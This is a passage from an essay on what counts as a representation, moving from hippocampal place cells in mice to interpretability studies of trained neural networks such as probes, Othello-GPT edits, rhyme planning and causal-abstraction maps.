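The same issue arises with the best-known candidates for Tolman's cognitive map. A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Different cells have different fields, which together cover the whole space. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire at many places that form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Researchers think these cells help the animal keep track of distance and direction.

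Anyone who records from enough place cells can work out where a rat is. If the cells that usually fire near the window are active, the rat is probably near the window. Researchers call this decoding, but the rat's own brain may not do it. Suppose a rat always slows down as it approaches the place where it gets food. A researcher could decode its position from its heart rate, or from a cell that only registers its running speed. Those signals would contain information about the rat's position even if no part of its brain used that information to find food.

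Robinson, Descamps and colleagues noted in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020) that most research on place cells had been correlational. Some experiments had provided causal evidence. Ryan and colleagues, for example, revived a fear memory by activating hippocampal cells with light. But the cells in such experiments mostly responded to the surroundings as a whole rather than to particular places within them.

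### Activating place cells in a mouse

Robinson and colleagues held each mouse's head still while the mouse ran along a two-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, it had to stop in a certain zone, wait 3 seconds and lick at least three times. The trial failed if the mouse licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the wall at the end. The mice succeeded on about 61% of trials.

The neurons contained one protein that glowed when they were active and another that made them fire under a laser. In an average session, the researchers recorded about 605 neurons and found 141 place cells. They picked out those that normally fired in the reward zone, or those that normally fired near the start, and activated them for one second whenever the mouse crossed a point in the middle of the track. In control sessions they activated neurons that were not place cells.

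| Cells activated in the middle of the track | What the mice did |
|---|---|
| Reward-zone place cells | They licked more at that point, before reaching the reward zone. |
| Start-zone place cells | They did not lick more there, but spent more time beyond the reward zone. |
| Other neurons | Neither measure changed detectably, although more neurons responded to the laser. |

The first result comes from 12 sessions with eight mice. On average, only about 15 of the reward-zone cells responded to the laser. Licking increased more in sessions where more of these cells responded, but the total number of activated neurons did not predict the change, so it is unlikely that the laser simply excited the mice. Some neurons outside the recorded layer probably fired too, so the researchers could not fully control which cells they activated.

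This is strong evidence that something in the mouse's brain uses the activity of place cells, because if their firing were only a by-product, inducing it would have had no effect. The experiment also goes beyond the behavioural data that Anderson had in mind, which reveal only the whole chain from stimulus to response. Robinson and colleagues put the mouse into an internal state that the sights around it would not have produced, and observed what that state led to.

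What the cells represent is less certain. In this task the mouse always licks in the reward zone, so the cells might mean "this is the reward zone" or something closer to "lick now". A stimulus–response theorist would prefer the second. The result with the start-zone cells fits well with the cells representing place, since a mouse that thinks it is further back should run too far. But those cells normally fire while the mouse is running fast, so they might also mean "keep running". To separate place from action, experimenters could train mice to respond differently at the same place depending on a signal, and then activate the same cells under each signal. If the cells represent the place, the mouse's response should change with the signal.

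Place cells may also carry more than position. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded place cells in rats as they navigated a honeycomb-shaped maze to a goal. The cells' firing depended on the rat's direction as well as its position. Each cell's preferred directions converged on a point, and these points clustered around the goal. When the experimenters moved the goal, the points moved towards its new location. The rat could use such a signal to choose which way to go, although recordings alone cannot prove that it does.

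The activation in Robinson and colleagues' experiment also had lasting effects. After sessions in which the laser activated reward-zone cells, the mice licked less in the real reward zone, even with the laser off. Many place cells, including some the laser had not activated, now fired at different points on the track, and more of their fields lay near the middle. The stimulation therefore changed the map as well as briefly activating part of it, which makes it harder to say what any one cell contributes.

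The experiment also does not show that animals always need place cells to navigate. *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior* (2024) refers to evidence that they are required for finding a hidden reward zone on a straight track. But animals can also follow landmarks or keep a running total of their movements, and *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal without a working hippocampus. The brain may therefore have more than one way to guide an animal to the same place, and an experiment on one of them does not show which the brain normally uses. Even where place cells do matter, the 2024 article reports that surprisingly little is known about which outputs of the hippocampus guide behaviour.

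### Doubts about the word

Some philosophers suspect that the word "representation" is part of the problem. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Favela and Machery report four experiments in which they gave neuroscientists and psychologists short descriptions of brain activity. The scientists were generally unsure whether to call the activity a representation. Favela and Machery took this to mean that scientists are unsure what a representation is, and concluded that brain scientists should reform the concept or stop using it.

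Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the study, welcomes the experiments but thinks the conclusion depends on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. The conclusion does seem hasty. Biologists disagree about what counts as a species but still find the word useful. A neuroscientist might also have a good reason to hesitate over a short description, because it may cover what a cell responds to but not what the rest of the brain does with the response.

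Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, surveyed authors in two fields, including place-cell research, because there was no widely accepted view of what makes neural activity a representation. Vilarroya thought this lack of agreement had not hindered actual research. The activation experiment supports that judgement, because its results would be the same if Robinson and colleagues had said only that the cells' activity correlates with the mouse's position and influences where it licks.

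That description does leave out that a mouse licking in the middle of the track has mistaken where it is. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the cells are supposed to keep track of, as with the frog that snaps at a pellet.

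## Finding and testing representations in trained neural networks

Robinson and colleagues could make a few chosen place cells fire in a mouse, but their laser probably activated other neurons too, and they could not repeat a trial with only one cell changed. Researchers can do this with an artificial neural network. Because the network is a long series of additions and multiplications on a computer, they can read every number it calculates, change one and run the same input again. Someone who posits an inner state in a network can therefore look for it and find out what happens when they alter it.

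A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer recalculates the list, taking the earlier tokens into account. The activations change with the input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training. A small model may have 512 activations for each token in each of eight layers. Reading these numbers does not reveal what, if anything, they represent, and a single activation often corresponds to nothing that a person would recognise.

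### Probes and control tasks

To find out whether a language model registers parts of speech, researchers can collect its activations for many words, label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and train a probe to predict the labels from the activations. The language model itself does not change. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied several kinds of probe. The simplest is linear. If h is the list of activations for a word, then

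probabilities of the labels = softmax(A · h + b)

where A and b are numbers that the probe learns. Each label gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose there are two activations, 3 and 1, and b is zero. If the weights for "noun" are 1 and −1, its score is 3 − 1 = 2. If the weights for "verb" are 0 and 1, its score is 1. The probe then gives "noun" a probability of about 73%. A nonlinear probe has at least one extra layer between the activations and the scores, so it can do more of the work itself.

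This creates a problem, because an accurate probe may have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. If the activations identify the word "cat", a powerful probe can simply memorise that "cat" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang therefore added a control task. They gave every word a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is no help with such labels, and the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

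selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identify real parts of speech about equally well, but the large nonlinear one does nearly as well on nonsense labels, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Perhaps it was more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

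*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a network genuinely encodes the property, which is a little too strong. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the answers to a random task. Its proposed probing method scored 74.5% on a control task, only about 20 points less than on the real one, although another test had suggested that this method was the more selective one. The labels in a control task depend only on the word, so any information that identifies the word is a large part of what is needed to predict the label.

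A different control mostly avoids this difficulty. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports on networks that have to keep track of something as they read a sequence, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. This task needs two states, as column addition does. The researchers trained control probes with each sequence given the labels of another. These probes were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time. The activations therefore clearly distinguished the two states. But a probe can't show whether the network uses the distinction. A researcher might likewise decode a rat's position from its heart rate, even if the rat doesn't use its heart rate to navigate.

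### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to answer both questions used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of the moves does not directly show which colour is on a square.

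In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The model received no information about the board, the colours or the rules, and its only task was to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

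Li and colleagues trained another copy of the Othello model without any games that began with the move C5, one of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so the model had not simply memorised games. In principle, it could still have learned many rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which, without keeping track of the board.

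They therefore trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% error rate of linear probes on an untrained copy of the model. A nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained model and about 26% of the time on the untrained one. The same kind of probe had the same opportunity to learn the task in both cases, so the model's training must account for most of the difference.

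Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why linear probes had failed. The Othello model encodes squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Suppose an activation is +1 if a square holds the current player's disc and −1 if it holds an opponent's disc. On Black's turn +1 means black, and on White's turn it means white. A linear probe for "black" gives +1 the same score on both turns, so it is often wrong, while a nonlinear probe can account for whose turn it is. When they trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

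So the researchers had used a probe for one content to find a state, and later assigned that state a better content. Egan had allowed for this in her reply to Mace and Roskies. But "mine" is more than a gloss that suits the experimenters, because the model's own calculations also distinguish the player about to move from the opponent. Some parts of the model use only the past moves of the player about to move, and others use only the opponent's.

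### Editing the board

If the model uses its record of the board, a change to the record should change its moves. Li and colleagues took a game in progress and altered the activations until the probe reported a different colour on one square. They did this in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original colour. Nanda and colleagues found a simpler method. In each layer they added a fixed list of numbers, the direction d that their probe had learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty":

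new activations = old activations + α · d

where α sets the size of the change. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc on a board that no legal game can reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
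| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The figures are averages over 1,000 cases. After an edit, the model almost always predicted the moves that would be legal on the edited board, even though the list of moves it received had not changed. This is strong evidence that it uses the board state to predict moves.

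The impossible boards are especially informative because no sequence of legal moves leads to them. A behaviourist could accept an internal state as a summary of past inputs, like the carry in column addition, but here the edited state does not summarise any legal game. The model still predicts the right moves, apparently because the state has parts that stand for separate squares and the model can combine them in new ways. Chalmers required this kind of structure when he explained how a computer differs from Putnam's rock.

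Othello-GPT can sometimes find legal moves without first working out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues expected the correct board to appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from about the thirtieth move, the legal moves often appeared first, and this happened more often as the board filled up. Most empty squares may be legal late in a game, so a simpler rule could be enough. Yet edits to the model's board representation still worked in these positions, with only 0.11 errors on average. The model seems to have more than one way to find a legal move, much as a rat in a maze may either head for a place or repeat a turn.

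The result holds across several models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test on seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They matched the models' activations to the board using a method that needs no labelled examples, with accuracies of up to 99%.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model trained on ordinary text might work quite differently from one trained on Othello, which is a small domain with exact rules. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. The model produces one token at a time, so it might choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line.

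The model was given a first line that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues examined the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had already broken the activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to occur with a certain word or topic. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature, it wrote a line that led up to "green", although "green" does not rhyme with "grab it". In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word about 70% of the time.

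Features active at the line break therefore influence both the last word and the words that lead up to it. Hull's anticipatory goal response had a similar role, but salivation could indicate only that food was coming, whereas these features specify a particular word. A stimulus–response description of the model has to include this intermediate state.

Lindsey and colleagues traced these features partly through a substitute they had trained, which is more readable but only approximates parts of the original model. They then checked the results by altering the original. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their rhyming result is good evidence that this model sometimes selects a rhyme in advance, but it doesn't show how often models plan in other tasks.

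### Good directions from a bad map

A network can predict well and still lack a coherent model of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. The models almost always predicted a turn that was possible at the current junction. A probe also correctly identified the taxi's current junction more than 90% of the time.

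Vafa and colleagues then applied a stricter test, based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. If two routes end at the same junction and the taxis have the same destination, the same directions are possible from there. A model that tracks the junction should accept the same continuations after both routes. The model trained on shortest routes did so only about 10% of the time. The researchers also reconstructed the street map that the model's routes implied, and it contained many streets that do not exist, some in physically impossible positions.

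These failures hurt the model's performance when it had to take detours. Nearly all its routes were valid without detours, but the share fell to about two-thirds when the researchers forced a detour at 1% of the turns. A model trained on random journeys handled detours much better and also did better on the stricter test. Random journeys include many wrong turns, so the model had probably learned how to continue after one.

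An incoherent map could still be a representation, since a representation can be wrong. But if a model responds differently to the same junction depending on how the taxi got there, it may have no single state that stands for the junction. The probe's high accuracy does not show that such a state exists, because a probe can sort many different activations into one class even if the rest of the model treats them differently.

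The same doubt applies to Othello-GPT. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report evidence that it does not calculate the board state with one consistent procedure. It seems to have learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined result is usually right. This evidence concerns how the model calculates the board state, while the edits concern how it uses that state, so both findings can be correct.

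### Features in untrained networks

Probes find only properties that researchers have thought of. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features without labelled data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few features in a much larger collection. For a layer with 512 activations, the collection might contain 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. Researchers then give another language model the words that activate a feature, and it writes a description, such as "names of months". The description scores highly if a model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

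Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. The random copies had learned nothing and were useless at predicting text, but in the larger models their features often scored similarly to those of the trained models. The scores fell almost to chance only in a further control, in which the researchers replaced each input word with fresh random numbers.

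A random network can produce features like this because it still responds differently to different words. A feature that is active whenever the word "Tuesday" occurs can be described accurately, even though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. In the random copies, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few words.

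A feature that people can easily describe is not necessarily one that the network has learned or uses. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Gröger and colleagues proved that chance correlations between activations and a chosen property become more numerous as models grow. They then corrected for these chance correlations in data that had seemed to show different AI models converging on the same representations, and much of the convergence disappeared.

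The findings weaken the Othello result less, because Li and colleagues had compared trained and untrained networks from the start and found a large difference. They had also changed the network's internal state and observed the effect, which gives evidence that a high score for a description cannot provide.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that changing a state and observing the effect does not establish what a network does if researchers can define the state however they like.

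Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a certain algorithm. For example, the sentence "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other person's name. If someone changes the variable from "second" to "first", the algorithm answers "Kristi". To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on a sentence in which the first person gives, copy the part of its state thought to correspond to the variable into its run on the original sentence, and see whether it now answers "Kristi" too.

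The difficult part is to decide which part of the network's state corresponds to the variable. Researchers use an alignment map φ, which converts the activations h into a new list of numbers and can also be run backwards. They convert the activations, replace the numbers that are supposed to hold the variable, and convert the result back:

new h = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen part copied from φ(h′))

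where h′ comes from the other sentence. Usually they allow only linear maps, and a computer searches for the one that makes the network agree with the algorithm most often. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if φ can be as complicated as one likes. They assumed that

- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
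- in every layer, some activations would produce any given output;
- the network is large enough to fit the steps of the algorithm in the right order;
- the network gives the right answers to the task.

Under these conditions, every algorithm that solves the task has a map that matches the network to it perfectly, at least for changes that copy in states produced by other inputs.

The reason is roughly that the map can do the algorithm's computation itself. The activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can calculate the value that the algorithm's variable would have and put it in the chosen place. After the researchers replace that value, the map can calculate the algorithm's new answer and select activations that make the network give it. The network contributes only a record of its input and the ability to produce any answer. Anderson had matched rival theories of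 mental images in a similar way, and Putnam's argument about the rock also depends on an unrestricted choice of mapping.

Sutter and colleagues have found such maps in practice. They trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights and got perfect agreement with the algorithm for the two names, although these models could not do the task at all. In a smaller network with random weights, agreement with an algorithm for comparing pairs of inputs exceeded 80%. Both results hold for examples not used to train the maps. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the right map. For one other algorithm, agreement stayed at about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps.

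Without some restriction on the maps between a network and an algorithm, the claim that the network implements the algorithm is empty. The most common choice is to allow only linear maps. With these, a language model with 410 million weights agreed almost perfectly with the algorithm only after full training, and agreement improved roughly as the model got better at the task. Another reason to prefer linear maps is that each unit in a network begins by calculating a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can use a linearly encoded property directly. Heemskerk similarly required that later parts of the brain be able to decode a state's content.

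This reason is not conclusive, because a network can decode a property over several layers, and researchers have found some properties that networks do not encode linearly. Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss real representations, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and nobody has a principled rule for which maps to allow.

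Researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and count only how much better the map does on the trained one. They can also test a map on kinds of input that differ from those it was fitted on. The map in the proof needs perfect information about the network and its states, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting. Another useful measure is how complicated the map has to be. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, simpler maps were enough as training went on, so training changed something about the network even though a complicated map could match it from the beginning.

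The Othello result passes these tests fairly well. The original nonlinear probe was open to suspicion, but Nanda and colleagues then used linear directions to read and change the model's representation of the board, and an untrained model gave much worse results.

### Criteria for a representation

Several authors have recently tried to say what a network must contain to have a representation or a "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, start from probes. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. A network in the robot contains a model of the room if a simple function g of its activations always gives the same result as a simple description φ of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan:

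g(activations) = φ(room)

Both functions must be simple, since otherwise they could do the computation themselves. For the model to count as learned, there must also be no equally simple function that can read the same facts directly off the input. For example, simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of which capital belongs to which country, so a language model may not have had to learn it. In Othello, a linear function of the moves can determine whether a square is occupied, but not which colour is on it. By this standard, Othello-GPT learned a model of the colours but only copied the information about empty squares.

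Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave accuracy out of the definition. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of all possible games, but they see no point in saying it has a model of the game. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not rule out such a table.

Millière and Buckner hold that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. Probes test whether the state carries the information, and interventions test whether the system uses it. Millière and Buckner also require that the state can be wrong, which depends on what it is supposed to do. Training can settle what a network's states are supposed to do, as natural selection does for a frog's, because training preserves states that help with the task.

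They also propose a test for error. Suppose a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. The researchers first check whether a probe classifies the subject as plural. If it does, they change the activations to "singular" and leave the rest alone. If the model then writes the correct verb, its mistake probably came from a false representation of the subject. This tests error better than the Othello edits, in which the researchers created the false state themselves. It still relies on a theory of what the state is for, since someone could say that the state only ever meant "write a plural verb".

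For a world model, Millière and Buckner require at least that relations among the states mirror relations among the things represented, and that the system's success depends on the match. Other philosophers and psychologists ask for more. Applied to Othello-GPT, the demands come to this:

| Demand | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|
| A simple function can read the board off the activations. | Yes |
| The same kind of function cannot read it off the moves. | Yes for the colours, no for empty squares |
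| Changing the state changes the predicted moves accordingly. | Yes |
| The model is coherent across the whole game. | Disputed |
| The system can use it to try out future moves. | No evidence |

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that language models already meet the conditions of all the main theories of representation, because the models' internal states carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Several of these claims have good evidence, but it comes from different studies of different models. For example, a board state in a small model trained on Othello games may meet one condition, while a colour space in a large language model may meet another. To show that a particular state is a representation, researchers would have to test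 it against all of a theory's conditions.

Researchers have found that language models' activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) warns against concluding from this that the model represents colours. Such matches are easy to find, and this one might be a coincidence. It might also arise because the way people use colour words mirrors the colours, in which case the match with the words could explain the model's behaviour better. Williams thinks a match can give an internal state content about the world only if the system exploits the match in a way that explains its success at a task. For a model that receives and produces only text, it is unclear which tasks would qualify.

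Landau and Keren ask for much the same evidence. They think researchers should identify the vehicles of representation, explain how they contribute to success and failure, and establish their causal role. Finding similar activations in two models is not enough, because the similarity doesn't show what the activations are about.

### Testing models by their answers

In many studies of language models, researchers examine only the model's behaviour. They give it a reasoning problem or a personality questionnaire and infer its abilities or traits from its answers. This approach has the same weakness as strict behaviourism, because systems that work differently can give the same answers.

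Millière and Buckner describe the problem as a difference between performance and competence. A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the questions, or because a shallow pattern happens to lead to the right answers. Some models that could solve advanced mathematical problems still failed variations of the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A model may also do badly on a test because the wording prevents it from using an ability it has.

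A defender of such tests can reply that careful behavioural experiments rule out many explanations. Tests using sentences like the one about the keys and the cabinet do this, as the devaluation experiments did for rats. Vafa and colleagues also discovered the incoherent map mainly by testing which continuations the model accepted. The criticism is therefore fair when aimed at questionnaires and single scores, but not at behavioural experiments in general. It applies most clearly to researchers who have access to a model's activations and still rely on its answers alone, because they lack Skinner's excuse that nobody could alter the inner processes directly.

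Examining a network's internal states does not guarantee a correct account of what it represents either. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes that seemed to detect whether a language model takes a statement to be true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They had apparently learned to recognise something that often accompanies truth, such as a simple positive sentence. Without the negated sentences, a control of the kind behavioural psychologists use, the researchers might have concluded that they had found the model's beliefs.

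### Where interpretability stands

Interpretability research tries to explain how networks work internally, and many of its clearest results concern single tasks. Millière and Buckner report that researchers have identified circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, that make verbs agree with their subjects. When Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at agreement. This is direct evidence that a network can use an internal record of grammatical number to make verbs agree with their subjects.

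Networks can also learn procedures that do not depend on particular words. Wu and colleagues trained one to find the value of a variable in computer programs with lines such as a = 5, b = a and c = b. At first it relied on shortcuts, but it later learned a way to follow such chains whatever the variables and values. The evidence is more mixed for models trained on ordinary text. These can form a general circuit for simple logical arguments, but knowledge about the world stored elsewhere in the model can override the circuit when an argument conflicts with that knowledge.

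Researchers have also built tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. These translations are much more detailed claims about content than the output of a probe with three labels, and they are open to the same doubts. The translator is itself a powerful network, so it could pick up a few recognisable words and produce a plausible description from what it has learned usually goes with them, just as a large probe can learn parts of speech by itself. Researchers can check this by giving the translator activations from an untrained model, or by changing one part of the activity while keeping the input the same. For example, if the translation describes a model as about to end its line with "rabbit", replacing the part of the activity for "rabbit" with the part for "green" should change both the translation and the line the model writes.
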